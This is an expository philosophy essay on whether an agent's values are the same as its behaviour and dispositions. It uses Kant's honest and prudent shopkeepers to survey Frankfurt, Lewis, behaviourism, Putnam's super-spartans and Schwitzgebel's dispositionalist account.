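# Whether an agent's values are the same thing as its dispositions and behaviour, and how values can be measured

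## What it is for an agent to have values

An agent's values are the things it cares about in a lasting way, whether or not those things are good. An agent is anything that pursues ends, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a computer program. Nobody can observe a value directly, so people usually infer values from conduct. Some philosophers have gone further and identified values with conduct, or with tendencies towards it. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the standard example of why that step is contentious. A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. Kant pointed out that this does not show that the shopkeeper acts on a principle of honesty, because charging the same prices is also in his own interest.

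In a modern version of Kant's shopkeeper example, two shopkeepers have given correct change at every sale of their working lives. The honest shopkeeper does so because he values honesty, and the prudent one because he values his reputation, which one exposed swindle would destroy. Kant wanted to know when such conduct has moral worth. The question here is only whether the two men differ in their values and, if they do, what the difference consists in.

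### Valuing, desiring, preferring and judging good

To desire something is to want it to be the case, whether for a moment or for many years. Many desires have nothing to do with what a person values. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both have these desires, but neither thinks the act has any worth, even a small amount that other considerations outweigh.

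A desire can be strong and lasting without being a value. Watson gives the example of a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. He may have them all his life and still see nothing to be said for acting on them. He doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining, unlike a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up for something he thinks better.

Watson located the difference in where a want comes from, since we can't tell it from what the person wants. Someone may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment, or because eating is pleasant. The shopkeepers fit this well, because both want to give the right change but the want has a different source in each.

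A preference ranks one option above another, and it too can leave out the reason for the ranking. Both shopkeepers rank giving correct change above giving short change. To tell them apart by their preferences, we have to ask about more unusual options, such as being honest while the whole town thinks you a cheat, or cheating while the whole town thinks you honest. The honest shopkeeper would presumably choose the first and the prudent shopkeeper the second. Preferences like these come close to values, but most preferences do not. For example, a person can rank two wallpapers without caring about either.

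The relation between valuing something and judging it good is harder to settle. In 1975 Watson treated them as nearly the same. He suggested that an agent's values are the ends and principles it would set out, calmly and without self-deception, as making for a good and defensible life. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports that Watson later withdrew this view because judging a thing good has no fixed connection with motivation. Kubala also borrows an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a reader judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable without having any emotional stake in them. A person can judge any number of things good but has limited time and emotion to give them.

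Kubala argues that a person can also value something without believing it valuable. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional football is a waste of everyone's time. He then lives in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, starts watching the matches, learns about the players, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. His disappointment seems to him perfectly appropriate, but he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Rafael may value only the excitement of the tournament, which Kubala would test by seeing whether he keeps watching after it ends. Or he may have come to believe, without noticing, that football is valuable. Kubala answers that the only evidence for this belief would be Rafael's new feelings and habits, so the belief would explain nothing that they do not. This case is less secure than that of the sagas because it depends on taking Rafael's "no"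 at face value. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who treats attitudes as broad patterns in how a person lives, argued instead in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) that desiring something, valuing it and believing it good are almost the same thing.

### Lewis's proposal: to value is to desire to desire

If valuing is neither plain desire nor a judgement of goodness, it might be a desire about one's own desires. This idea draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the paper's best-known cases, two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire she acts on. Both may take the drug equally often, but only the unwilling addict acts on a desire she does not want to act on.

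In 1989 David Lewis turned this idea into a definition: valuing "is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Jahn and Beck, *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, 2023). The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so she does not value it. The same is true of the mother at the bath. The definition also avoids a risk of circularity. Lewis pointed out that anyone who defines valuing something as believing it valuable must then explain that belief without mentioning valuing again.

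Lewis needed a non-circular definition of valuing because he used it to define value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999), he says that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. This theory of what is good is separate from his account of the attitude of valuing, and only the attitude matters for the shopkeepers.

Frankfurt describes a case, retold by Watson, that is a problem for Lewis's account. A man is curious about what addiction is like, so he wants to desire heroin, but he doesn't want to act on that desire. Lewis's formula implies that he values heroin, which he plainly does not. The obvious repair is to require that he also want the desire to move him to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

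Watson had already objected to that stronger condition. A desire about a desire is still a desire, and adding it to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". This doesn't explain why the higher desire should represent the agent's own view. A person might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton addict is to her first-order ones. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt's developed view adds that the agent must be satisfied with the higher desire, meaning that he has no still higher aversion to it. This stops the regress of ever-higher desires, but someone who has never thought about the matter also lacks such an aversion, and so meets the condition too.

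No analysis of valuing is generally accepted. Rossi and colleagues object to all the standard ones, which explain valuing in terms of first-order or second-order desires, beliefs, caring, or some mixture of these. They propose that to value a thing is to have a sentiment towards it. The argument about the shopkeepers does not depend on which analysis is right, since any of them can distinguish a man attached to honesty from a man attached to his reputation.

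### Dispositions, and how something can mask them

Many theories of value use the concept of a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example is the fragility of a glass. Its trigger is a knock, its manifestation is breaking, and its causal basis is whatever in the glass's structure makes it break when knocked. A porcelain cup is also fragile but has a different structure, so one kind of disposition can have more than one basis. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions notes that whether every disposition must have a basis is an open question in metaphysics.

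A glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for a century and then melts in a fire was fragile the whole time. An object doesn't have to do anything to have a disposition. The encyclopedia describes this as mysterious, because it means that two objects can differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances.

A glass packed in thick foam does not break when dropped, but it is as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. This is a problem for the simplest definition of "fragile", which is "would break if knocked", because the packed glass would not break. Jahn and Beck answer by distinguishing the disposition to break when knocked, which the packed glass lacks, from the disposition to break when knocked while unpacked, which it has.

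Agents can also have untriggered and masked dispositions. Suppose the prudent shopkeeper would cheat if he were certain that nobody could find out. If his shop is always full, the disposition is never triggered. Suppose instead that he is alone with a customer who cannot see the coins. He means to keep some back, but after forty years he counts out the right sum from habit, which masks the disposition. In both cases, an observer sees him give the correct change.

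Low spirits can do the same to a value. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith takes up Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can make people lose the will to pursue a good they still see clearly. Smith concludes that judging something desirable motivates a person only when no such condition interferes.

### Four meanings of "the effects of a value"

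Someone who says that two agents with the same effects must have the same values might mean any of four things by "effects".

The narrowest is recorded behaviour, meaning what observers have seen the agent do and heard it say. The shopkeepers' recorded behaviour is identical. Their sales all match, and we can stipulate that their remarks about honesty do too, since a man who values his reputation has good reason to praise honesty in public.

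A much wider meaning covers everything the agent would do in any situation, including situations that never arise. The two shopkeepers differ on this meaning. If a customer overpaid and was leaving town for good, with no witness, the honest shopkeeper would run after him, while the prudent one might well keep the money. Pretence also matters less, because the situations include ones in which the agent stops pretending. But the situations have to be limited to ones that leave the agent's values unchanged. If a blow to the head turned the honest shopkeeper into a thief, his thefts would be no evidence of what he valued before it. It is hard to identify the right situations without already knowing the agent's values.

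Wider again is the agent's behaviour together with the effects of the value on its feelings and thoughts. Both men discover one evening that they have short-changed a stranger by accident. Both return the money the next day. In the night between, the honest shopkeeper felt guilty towards the stranger and the prudent shopkeeper worried about who might have noticed. It is possible to imagine a prudent shopkeeper so convinced that every fraud comes to light that he would never cheat anybody, in any circumstances. His thoughts at the till would still be about exposure. (His behaviour might also give him away elsewhere, for instance where telling the truth would cost him his good name.)

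The widest meaning is the full causal profile, which is everything that a state would cause, and everything that would cause it, in all possible circumstances. This adds effects that the agent neither shows nor feels, such as what the prudent shopkeeper's memory retains about who was standing near the counter. It also adds what would produce or weaken the state. For example, a man might become concerned for his reputation after a public humiliation, and might lose that concern if he came to believe that other people's opinions were worthless. A concern for honesty might survive the same change of mind.

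The more broadly "effects" is defined, the easier it is to believe that the same effects mean the same values, and the harder it is to check. Anyone with access to the shop can compare two records of sales, but nobody can observe everything that one man would do, let alone compare two full causal profiles.

### Behaviour as evidence and behaviour as the thing itself

Hardly anyone denies that behaviour is evidence of what an agent values. It is a further claim that valuing consists in behaviour or a tendency to it. A fever, for example, is good evidence of an infection, but the infection is not the high temperature. People who move from the first claim to the second often rely on a true observation, which Watson also made, that we would stop believing someone had a value if it never inclined him to act in circumstances where it should. This is a reason to withdraw the attribution, but it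 doesn't show that valuing consists in such inclinations, just as infections don't consist of symptoms even though we would stop believing in one that never produced a symptom or a positive test.

Jahn and Beck call the two sides the "surface-account" and the "layer-account". On the surface-account, to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the layer-account, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. This state causes the dispositions, so they are evidence for it. The two accounts support different conclusions about Barak, who was once an attentive partner to Abby but has fallen into a severe depression. He no longer works at resolving their quarrels, her good and bad news barely affects him, and he gives her needs little weight in his decisions. Yet when asked, he says sincerely that he values the partnership.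 On the surface-account, he has stopped valuing it, but a defender of the layer-account can take his word as evidence that the underlying state is still there.

One could object that Barak still has his dispositions and the depression only masks them, as foam packing masks a glass's fragility. Jahn and Beck answer that he lacks the disposition to give weight to Abby's needs, whatever he would do if he were well. They admit that philosophers can dispute which of these dispositions matters for valuing, and they do not choose between the accounts.

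Even if values are dispositions, recorded behaviour is only evidence of them, because it is a small sample of what an agent would do. Suppose the prudent shopkeeper dies without ever having had a safe chance to cheat. If values are recorded behaviour, he and the honest shopkeeper had the same values. If values are dispositions, their values differed, because the prudent shopkeeper would have cheated given a safe chance and the honest one would not. If values are states underlying those dispositions, the two men differed at every sale in their motives for dealing fairly.

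## Behaviourism about values

Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is only behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. If they are right, the honest and the prudent shopkeeper have different values only if they differ in what they do or would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this doctrine from two weaker positions with the same name. One is only that claims about mental states need behavioural evidence. The other is that psychologists should study behaviour and not the inner mind. A psychologist could follow that rule and still think that values are inner states. The philosophical doctrine is about what valuing is, or what the word means.

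### Carnap, Hempel and Ryle

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in Vienna around 1930, thought that a statement such as "She values honesty" means only as much as somebody could test. One of them, Rudolf Carnap, argued in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932/33) that every sentence of psychology can be translated into the language of physics. He compared "This wooden support is very firm" with "Mr A is now excited". On his account, the first means that the wood has a structure that lets it carry a light load without bending much. The second means that Mr A's body, and especially his nervous system, has a structure that goes with a fast pulse and that leads, given certain stimuli, to agitated movements and vehement answers. Carnap thought that looking for excitement behind this state of the body was as mistaken as looking for an invisible power of firmness behind the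 structure of the wood. Any further claim about Mr A would be untestable and therefore, in Carnap's view, meaningless.

On this method, "She values honesty" means that the accountant is in a bodily state that makes her answer awkward questions truthfully and point out mistakes in her own favour. If the colleague insists that she also really cares about honesty, he adds nothing. She adds nothing by saying so herself either, because Carnap treats people's reports about their own minds as physical events from which others may infer the state of their bodies.

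Carl Hempel, another positivist, made the same claim about translation, and textbooks present him and Carnap as having defined mental words in terms of outward behaviour. Crawford argues in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that this is a misreading. Hempel's conditions for verifying "Paul has a toothache" included Paul's blood pressure and processes in his central nervous system, which nobody could work out from the meaning of "toothache". The positivists used "translation" for something much looser than synonymy, and a correlation that scientists had found by experiment was good enough. One of Carnap's examples was graphology, which was meant to find statistical links between features of handwriting and character traits. A translation of this kind could link valuing honesty to the slope of the accountant's letters without explaining what valuing honesty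 is.

If Crawford is right, Carnap could accept that two shopkeepers who act alike have different values, provided that their nervous systems differ. Textbook behaviourism rules this out, but it owes more to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) than to Carnap, and Ryle's analyses do concern overt behaviour. A Rylean would analyse "She values honesty" as an open-ended list of hypothetical statements: if she finds an error in her favour, she will point it out; if a friend asks for a candid opinion, she will give one; if a junior offers to backdate a receipt, she will refuse. Words such as "candid" and "refuse" already describe mental activity. Crawford points out that Ryle did not try to eliminate such words, whereas the positivists meant to replace all of them.

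Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle was a behaviourist. According to the blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), Julia Tanney denies it and Jason Stanley reads him as one. Place (1999), himself a behaviourist about beliefs and similar states, credited Ryle with showing that most ordinary psychological concepts, though not all, are dispositional. Valuing is more plausibly dispositional than most. A pain comes and goes, but an accountant who values honesty still values it while she is asleep, and a natural explanation is that she would still act honestly if the occasion arose.

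### The action-based theory of desire

Few philosophers now call themselves logical behaviourists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a related view, the action-based theory, as the most widely held theory of desire. According to its simple form, an organism desires a state of affairs p if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. A woman with a stutter is a counterexample, because she is disposed to act in a way that results in stuttering but has no desire to stutter.

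Michael Smith's version adds a belief, so that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p. The woman doesn't look for ways to stutter, so she no longer counts as desiring to. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this version too. A tennis player believes that if she serves in a certain way she will double fault. This makes her nervous, and her nerves dispose her to serve that way. She is therefore disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers therefore define a desire as a state whose function is to produce the actions that would satisfy it. This excludes the tennis player's case, because the belief that she will double fault doesn't have the function of making her do so.

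Each counterexample has a version about honesty. Someone who blurts out the truth as involuntarily as another person stutters does not thereby value honesty. A nervous liar may believe that touching his face will give him away, and that thought may make him touch it. He is then disposed to do what he believes will reveal the truth, although he wants to hide it.

The action-based theory also covers things desired as a means, which a theory of valuing has to exclude. The prudent shopkeeper satisfies Smith's definition without any nervous quirk, because he is disposed to do whatever he believes will make his dealings honest. Smith's theory correctly implies that he desires honest dealings, but he desires them as a means of protecting his name. An obvious amendment is to require that he would pursue honesty even if he thought it would do nothing for his reputation or for anything else he wants.

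Even with the amendment, the definition may be too broad. The blog post *thought experiments on desire* (2018) discusses Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios although he values neither turning them on nor anything that results from it. If he would also look for batteries when a radio was dead, he would satisfy Smith's definition as well. Perhaps he desires, in some thin sense, that radios be on, but it is much harder to believe that he values it. An accountant who corrected invoices the way Radioman turns on radios would not value honesty.

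### No behaviour belongs to one value alone

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach published an objection that many philosophers regard as the most damaging to behaviourism. How a person acts on a belief depends on what she wants, and how she acts on a desire depends on what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Chisholm's point with a dental appointment. Turning up at two o'clock is a sign of believing that the appointment is at two only if the patient wants to be on time. A patient with the same belief who wanted to avoid the dentist would stay at home. A behavioural definition of the belief therefore has to mention a desire, and vice versa, so neither definition gets rid of mental terms.

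The same is true of the accountant. Suppose she discovers that a client has overpaid. If she values honesty and recognises the overpayment, she will probably report it. If she mistakenly believes that the client owed the money, she will keep it without being any less honest. If she fears that the client will use the discovery to ruin a junior colleague, she may keep quiet even though she values honesty. A different accountant might report the overpayment because an audit is coming, or because she wants to embarrass the partner who sent the invoice. Hilary Putnam (1965) generalised the point in a note to *Brains and Behavior*, writing that knowing a creature prefers A to B does not tell us what it would do in any circumstances unless we also know its other preferences and beliefs.

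This objection defeats the attempt to define each value separately in purely behavioural terms. It is much weaker against Ryle, who never promised to do without mental words. It also does not show that two people with different values could match in everything they would ever do. Different values can lead to the same act, but a person's behaviour over a lifetime, or over all the lives he might have led, could still be enough to identify one set of beliefs and values.

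Behaviourists might also try to define all the mental terms together. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, shows how they could do it with a device that David Lewis introduced for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. The device is a Ramsey sentence, in which variables take the place of the troublesome terms. For the accountant it might begin as follows. There are three internal states, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Seeing a wrong invoice tends to cause x₂. The states x₁ and x₂ together tend to make a person correct the invoice, and x₃ tends to prevent this. If R is short for this whole description, the definition is:

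S values honesty if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃ (R(x₁, x₂, x₃) and S is in x₁).

Here x₁ is meant to be valuing honesty, x₂ the belief that the invoice is wrong, and x₃ something like a fear of dismissal. The definition mentions none of them by name, so it is not circular. (A serious attempt would need a great many more variables, if only to distinguish valuing honesty from fearing an audit.)

Philosophers have generally assumed that behaviourists cannot use this method, because behaviourists refuse to talk about inner states. Schlosser replies that they may talk about the causal bases of dispositions, just as anyone may talk about the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. These bases can interfere with one another. For example, someone who has drunk too much coffee may stay awake although he is tired, because the basis of one disposition blocks the effect of another. On Schlosser's proposal,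 the variables stand for such bases, and behaviourists still differ from functionalists in denying that the inner states represent anything.

This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to equate values with behaviour, because the repaired definition is about a person's inner states and how they affect one another. Two shopkeepers could give the same outward response in every situation and still differ in which inner states produce those responses, so one could satisfy the definition while the other did not.

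Schlosser rejects behaviourism, for a reason that applies especially to values. Most desires are for outcomes, and a person can have one before she knows how to achieve it. She may intend to move to another town, for example, without yet being disposed to do anything in particular about it. A value such as honesty is even more abstract. Correcting an invoice, admitting a mistake and declining to flatter a friend have no bodily movements in common. They are all honest because of how they relate to what the person believes is true, so it is hard to describe the pattern without saying what she has in mind. Schlosser adds that behaviourists have no place for inner speech. When the prudent shopkeeper silently thinks "someone may be watching", that thought is an event in him that is neither a disposition nor overt behaviour.

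### Super-spartans and perfect pretenders

Putnam gave another argument against behaviourism by describing people who feel pain without the usual behaviour. His super-spartans are adults who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, such as wincing, screaming or sweating, because they think it important not to show pain. They will still mention, in a pleasant voice, that they are in agony, and they admit that staying composed takes a great effort of will.

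A behaviourist could reply that the children of this community still cry, which gives everyone else grounds for attributing pain to the species. So Putnam imagined that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the code. He then removed verbal reports too, by imagining an "X-world" where people pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says nothing. Putnam concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, even if we add "normally" or "probably". He answered the complaint that nobody could test for such pain by saying that evidence from the brain might reveal it.

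In a similar imaginary community of smugglers, it is a disgrace to tell an outsider the truth. Some of the smugglers care about honesty but lie at the border as smoothly as the rest. This case is less convincing than Putnam's. A pain is felt, so it is easy to believe that someone who looks calm is in pain. But if a smuggler never acts honestly, one might well conclude that he has stopped valuing honesty. Signs that lying bothers him, such as reluctance beforehand or shame afterwards, would count against this conclusion. Therefore, unless feelings can be part of valuing something, or at least evidence of it, the smugglers are not a counterexample to the view that values are dispositions to overt behaviour.

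A behaviourist may answer that the X-worlders do have a disposition to scream, since they would scream if they gave up their code. The code masks the disposition, as foam packing masks the fragility of a glass. But the code is part of the person, unlike the packing, which is separate from the glass. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, proposes that the conditions that trigger a disposition to act must not include a change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring them about. Gandhi might have committed murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but it would be absurd to say that he therefore had a murderous disposition. If Milligan is right, we cannot infer an X-worlder's current dispositions from what he would do after a conversion.

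The opposite case is a person who shows every sign of a state without being in it. In *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* (1957), Putnam discussed a man, Jones, who exhibits all the symptoms of anger and yet may not be angry. Most pretenders are not a problem for a behaviourist who appeals to dispositions, because they would drop the act in some situations, as the prudent shopkeeper would if he thought it safe. A perfect pretender would not drop it in any situation. Suppose a third shopkeeper does not care about honesty but believes that a god watches every sale and punishes every lie. He will run after a departing customer with the change even when the street is empty.

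This man would cheat if he lost his faith, and a behaviourist will want to say that this is how he differs from the honest shopkeeper. Milligan's second restriction rules out that answer, because losing his faith would change the man's beliefs about what his acts lead to. One could reasonably think the restriction too strict here, since asking what people would do if they believed differently is a standard way to find out what they want. But a behaviourist who relies on this method is no longer identifying the man's values with his present tendencies to act. Schlosser describes a similar puzzle from the philosophy of dispositions. A sorcerer will turn a paper cup into a fragile one whenever something is about to strike it. The cup would break if struck, but it is not fragile now. This man's fear of the god plays the same role as the sorcerer, because it makes him respond as if he valued honesty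 when he does not.

### What the polio analogy explains

Putnam thought that behaviourists had misunderstood how mental words get their meaning, and he explained the mistake by comparing these words with the names of diseases. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before anyone discovered the virus. After the discovery, they said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. If "polio" had meant those symptoms, they would have been contradicting themselves, and so would an earlier doctor who said that a patient with all the symptoms might not have polio. Putnam found it more sensible to say that "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for such symptoms than to say that the word changed its meaning when the virus was discovered. If the meaning had changed, the doctors who had earlier said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong,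 because some of what they called polio had other causes.

Putnam's diagnosis was that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". The term "logical construction" comes from mathematics. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had defined numbers as sets, so that every statement about numbers became a statement about sets. Logical behaviourists hoped to turn statements about minds into statements about behaviour in the same way. Putnam thought this would fail for pain, as it would for polio, because pain normally causes groans and a cause cannot be defined as a list of its effects.

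If "valuing honesty" works like "polio", it refers to whatever normally produces honest dealing, candour and shame at having lied. The god-fearing shopkeeper is then like a patient who has the symptoms but not the virus, and a smuggler who cares about honesty but never shows it is like a carrier without symptoms. Putnam used the analogy for pain, but conceded that a man can have polio, though not a severe pain, without knowing it. Values fit the analogy better in this respect, because people can be wrong about what they value, as Rafael perhaps was about football.

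Polio turned out to have a single cause, but honest conduct may well have several. Putnam's kind of definition allows for this, because it leaves open how many causes investigators will find. However, the analogy with polio does not tell us which of those causes should count as values. Fear of punishment clearly would not count, but it is less clear what to say about a woman who is honest because her mother brought her up to find lying disgusting.

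In *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, the philosopher Max Hocutt defends behaviourism against the spartans. He argues that its critics attack a view few behaviourists have held, that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. Behaviourists need only say, he argues, that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. On this view, a spartan can be in pain without groaning, as long as he is disposed to act differently in some way from a spartan who is not in pain.

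This is a fair answer to the ordinary super-spartans, who say they are in pain when they are. To answer the case of the X-worlders, Hocutt would have to deny that they are possible or find some difference in their dispositions that Putnam overlooked. But his claim is modest enough that Putnam's side could accept it for nearly all real cases. Someone who thinks values are inner causes of conduct will also expect every value to affect conduct somewhere, as a virus normally produces symptoms.

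A related objection is that a behaviourist cannot use a person's values to explain their tendencies. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, describes a man called Brad, who tends to behave jealously at the least provocation. We might suppose that he does so because he is jealous, and not because he is rehearsing for a play. If his jealousy is just the tendency, it cannot cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself. A behaviourist can still use the tendency to explain a single outburst, as fragility explains why a glass broke. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, reports that most philosophers today think desires explain actions in this way. But the behaviourist still cannot use the value to explain the tendency itself, which is a serious loss in the case of the shopkeepers, who both tend to give correct change but differ in why they have that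 tendency.

### The Weather Watchers

Putnam's people can all act, but in *Mental Reality* (1994) Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, feelings and desires, and they may long for sunshine, but their bodies are incapable of any behaviour and they are not even disposed to behave. If such creatures are possible, a desire cannot be a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against that view of wanting.

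A behaviourist would naturally reply that the Weather Watchers would do something about the weather if they could. According to Milligan, Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals with the composition of Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into Milligan. At most, the Weather Watchers are disposed to acquire a disposition. Smith dismissed this distinction as a quibble. Milligan replies that it matters a good deal when we judge character, since we blame a man who is disposed to kill much more than one who could become so disposed. People with paralysis differ from the Weather Watchers because they may still be disposed to try.

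Milligan also looks for desires of this kind in ordinary life. People want things to have gone differently in the past, or want the sun to shine on some remote future date. One could object that these are idle wishes rather than desires, so Milligan gives the example of two friends, one of whom has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is really water. The other friend wants him to be right and, once he understands the paper, also wants the substance to be water for his friend's sake. He may want this very much, even though nothing he could do would make it so.

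Values can give rise to desires like this. A woman who values honesty may want her dead father to have been an honest man. She can search his papers to find out whether he was, but she can't make him so. But she will also tell the truth and expect it from others, so her value as a whole does dispose her to act. To hold a value with no link to action at all, a being would have to be much more like a Weather Watcher, which pursues nothing and is an agent only in a stretched sense.

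Strawson thought some real people might come close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act but left them able to feel pleasure and displeasure. If the accountant suffered such an injury, she would no longer correct invoices or even be disposed to try. But she might still be glad to hear that an honest colleague had been cleared of fraud, and upset to hear that the culprit had got away with it.

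## Values as dispositions to act, feel and think

Liberal dispositionalists hold that to value something is to have a broad set of dispositions to act, feel and think, in which the dispositions to act count no more than the others. They can therefore include the injured accountant's gladness for her honest colleague among her values, which a behaviourist cannot do.

### What the pattern contains

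Schwitzgebel developed this view for belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) and extended it to attitudes of every kind in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). One of the later paper's examples is valuing one's marriage. A woman who values her marriage will usually say that she does. She will also work through quarrels without grudging the time, give no serious thought to an affair, make some sacrifices in her career, and feel alarm if her husband's attitude seems to change. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who complain that a spouse doesn't value the marriage enough are complaining that the spouse fails to live like this.

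Schwitzgebel describes three kinds of disposition that make up an attitude: behavioural ones, ones that concern conscious experience, and cognitive ones, which are dispositions to pass from one mental state to another, for instance to form a plan or to dismiss a conflicting desire. Together they form the pattern that ordinary people would regard as typical of someone with the attitude. A person has the attitude if she fits the pattern closely enough, just as someone is an extravert if she is sufficiently sociable, talkative and fond of parties. No single disposition is essential, and each holds only if nothing interferes. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) gives the example of a father who wants his daughter to do well at school but won't encourage her to do her homework if the house is on fire.

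On this account, a creature's inner workings matter only because they support its pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from Beta Hydri who happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds, and they daydream about the praise they will get at home. Nobody on Earth knows how their minds work. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the visitors value molybdenum over gold, and he thinks this would be right even if the visitors were solid balsa wood.

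In the opposite case, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head. But Andi would guess three feet, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel denies that she believes the sentence. By the same reasoning, a swindler with "honesty is good" stored in his brain would not value honesty if the sentence made no difference to how he acted, felt or thought.

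The aliens are a convincing case partly because they have conscious experiences. Aliens that traded in the same way but felt nothing would fit only part of the pattern, as would a language model that praised honesty but felt nothing.

A more ordinary example is Ethan, a nineteen-year-old neighbour of Schwitzgebel's. Ethan had an expensive new pickup truck and went to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year university. Schwitzgebel never asked him which mattered more, but if the rest of Ethan's life followed the same pattern, as Schwitzgebel supposes, then Ethan valued his truck over his education. We could say almost as accurately that Ethan wanted the truck more or thought it more important. Schwitzgebel compares desiring and valuing to bravery and courage, which are largely the same pattern with a different emphasis. Valuing sounds more long-term and closer to what a person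 endorses on reflection, so it is odd to say that someone values eating a piece of cake.

The overlap is not complete. The reader who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without caring about them has only the intellectual part of the pattern. Ethan might be like that about education, and say sincerely that it matters more than any truck. Schwitzgebel would treat that statement as one disposition among many. He rejects intellectualism, the view that people have whatever attitudes they sincerely endorse, because it excuses people too easily. A man who treats women as stupid and enjoys his friends' failures could still take comfort in his egalitarian and generous attitudes. This is a good reason to want a concept of valuing that covers how people live, but a weaker reason to think that the man is wrong about himself, since people can fall short of values they really have.

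### How feelings and thoughts separate the shopkeepers

If feelings are part of valuing, the smugglers who lie smoothly at the border can still value honesty, as long as lying makes them ashamed. They also have an excuse for lying, because their community would disgrace them for telling the truth. Schwitzgebel argues similarly that the super-spartans and the Weather Watchers still have the relevant inner dispositions, and that both have an excuse for not showing the usual behaviour. The super-spartans have a reason to suppress it, and the Weather Watchers are incapable of it.

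The prudent shopkeeper also feels differently from the honest one, worrying about witnesses when the honest one would feel guilty. The god-fearing shopkeeper thinks about punishment whenever he is tempted. He would be relieved to learn that the god had overlooked one of his lies, but the honest shopkeeper would take no comfort from that.

Suppose the god also punishes insincere feelings, and over many years the man trains himself to feel real concern for his customers. He then fits most of the pattern for valuing honesty, so a liberal dispositionalist should say he has come to value it. That seems right, because people often end up caring about things they first took up out of fear.

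These descriptions use mental words such as "guilty" and "relieved". Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's objection to behaviourism and does not try to define mental words in non-mental terms. His account is therefore easier to defend than Carnap's, but less ambitious. We can use it to decide when to say that someone values honesty, but it assumes we already know what guilt is.

### In-between attitudes

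People's dispositions are not always consistent. A man on a diet sees a chocolate cake and feels an urge to reach for it, but he turns his eyes away, tells his friends he won't have any, and sincerely says to himself that he wants to resist. Most people would say he has two conflicting desires. Schwitzgebel prefers to say he has one mixed set of dispositions, like someone who is extraverted in some ways and introverted in others. If he gives in, his short-term dispositions were probably stronger. They mostly vanish once he has eaten the cake, and his long-term ones leave him with regret.

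Describing someone as having two desires still seems useful here. A man who is torn about the cake and a man who is lukewarm about it are both somewhere between wanting and not wanting it, but only the first is in conflict. A dispositionalist can tell them apart by describing their dispositions in more detail, but it is quicker to say that the first man wants two incompatible things.

In-between attitudes are more plausible in cases of bias. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often react as if they were not. He distinguishes the judgement such a person makes when speaking from their standing belief, which is in between. His later example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who says that people of all races are equally beautiful, and feels sincere in saying so. On the beach,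 her quickest judgements favour the white bathers. She has to make an effort to appreciate a photography exhibition of old black men, and to hold back her admiration for the white models in jeans advertisements. In her most reflective moments, she suspects this about herself.

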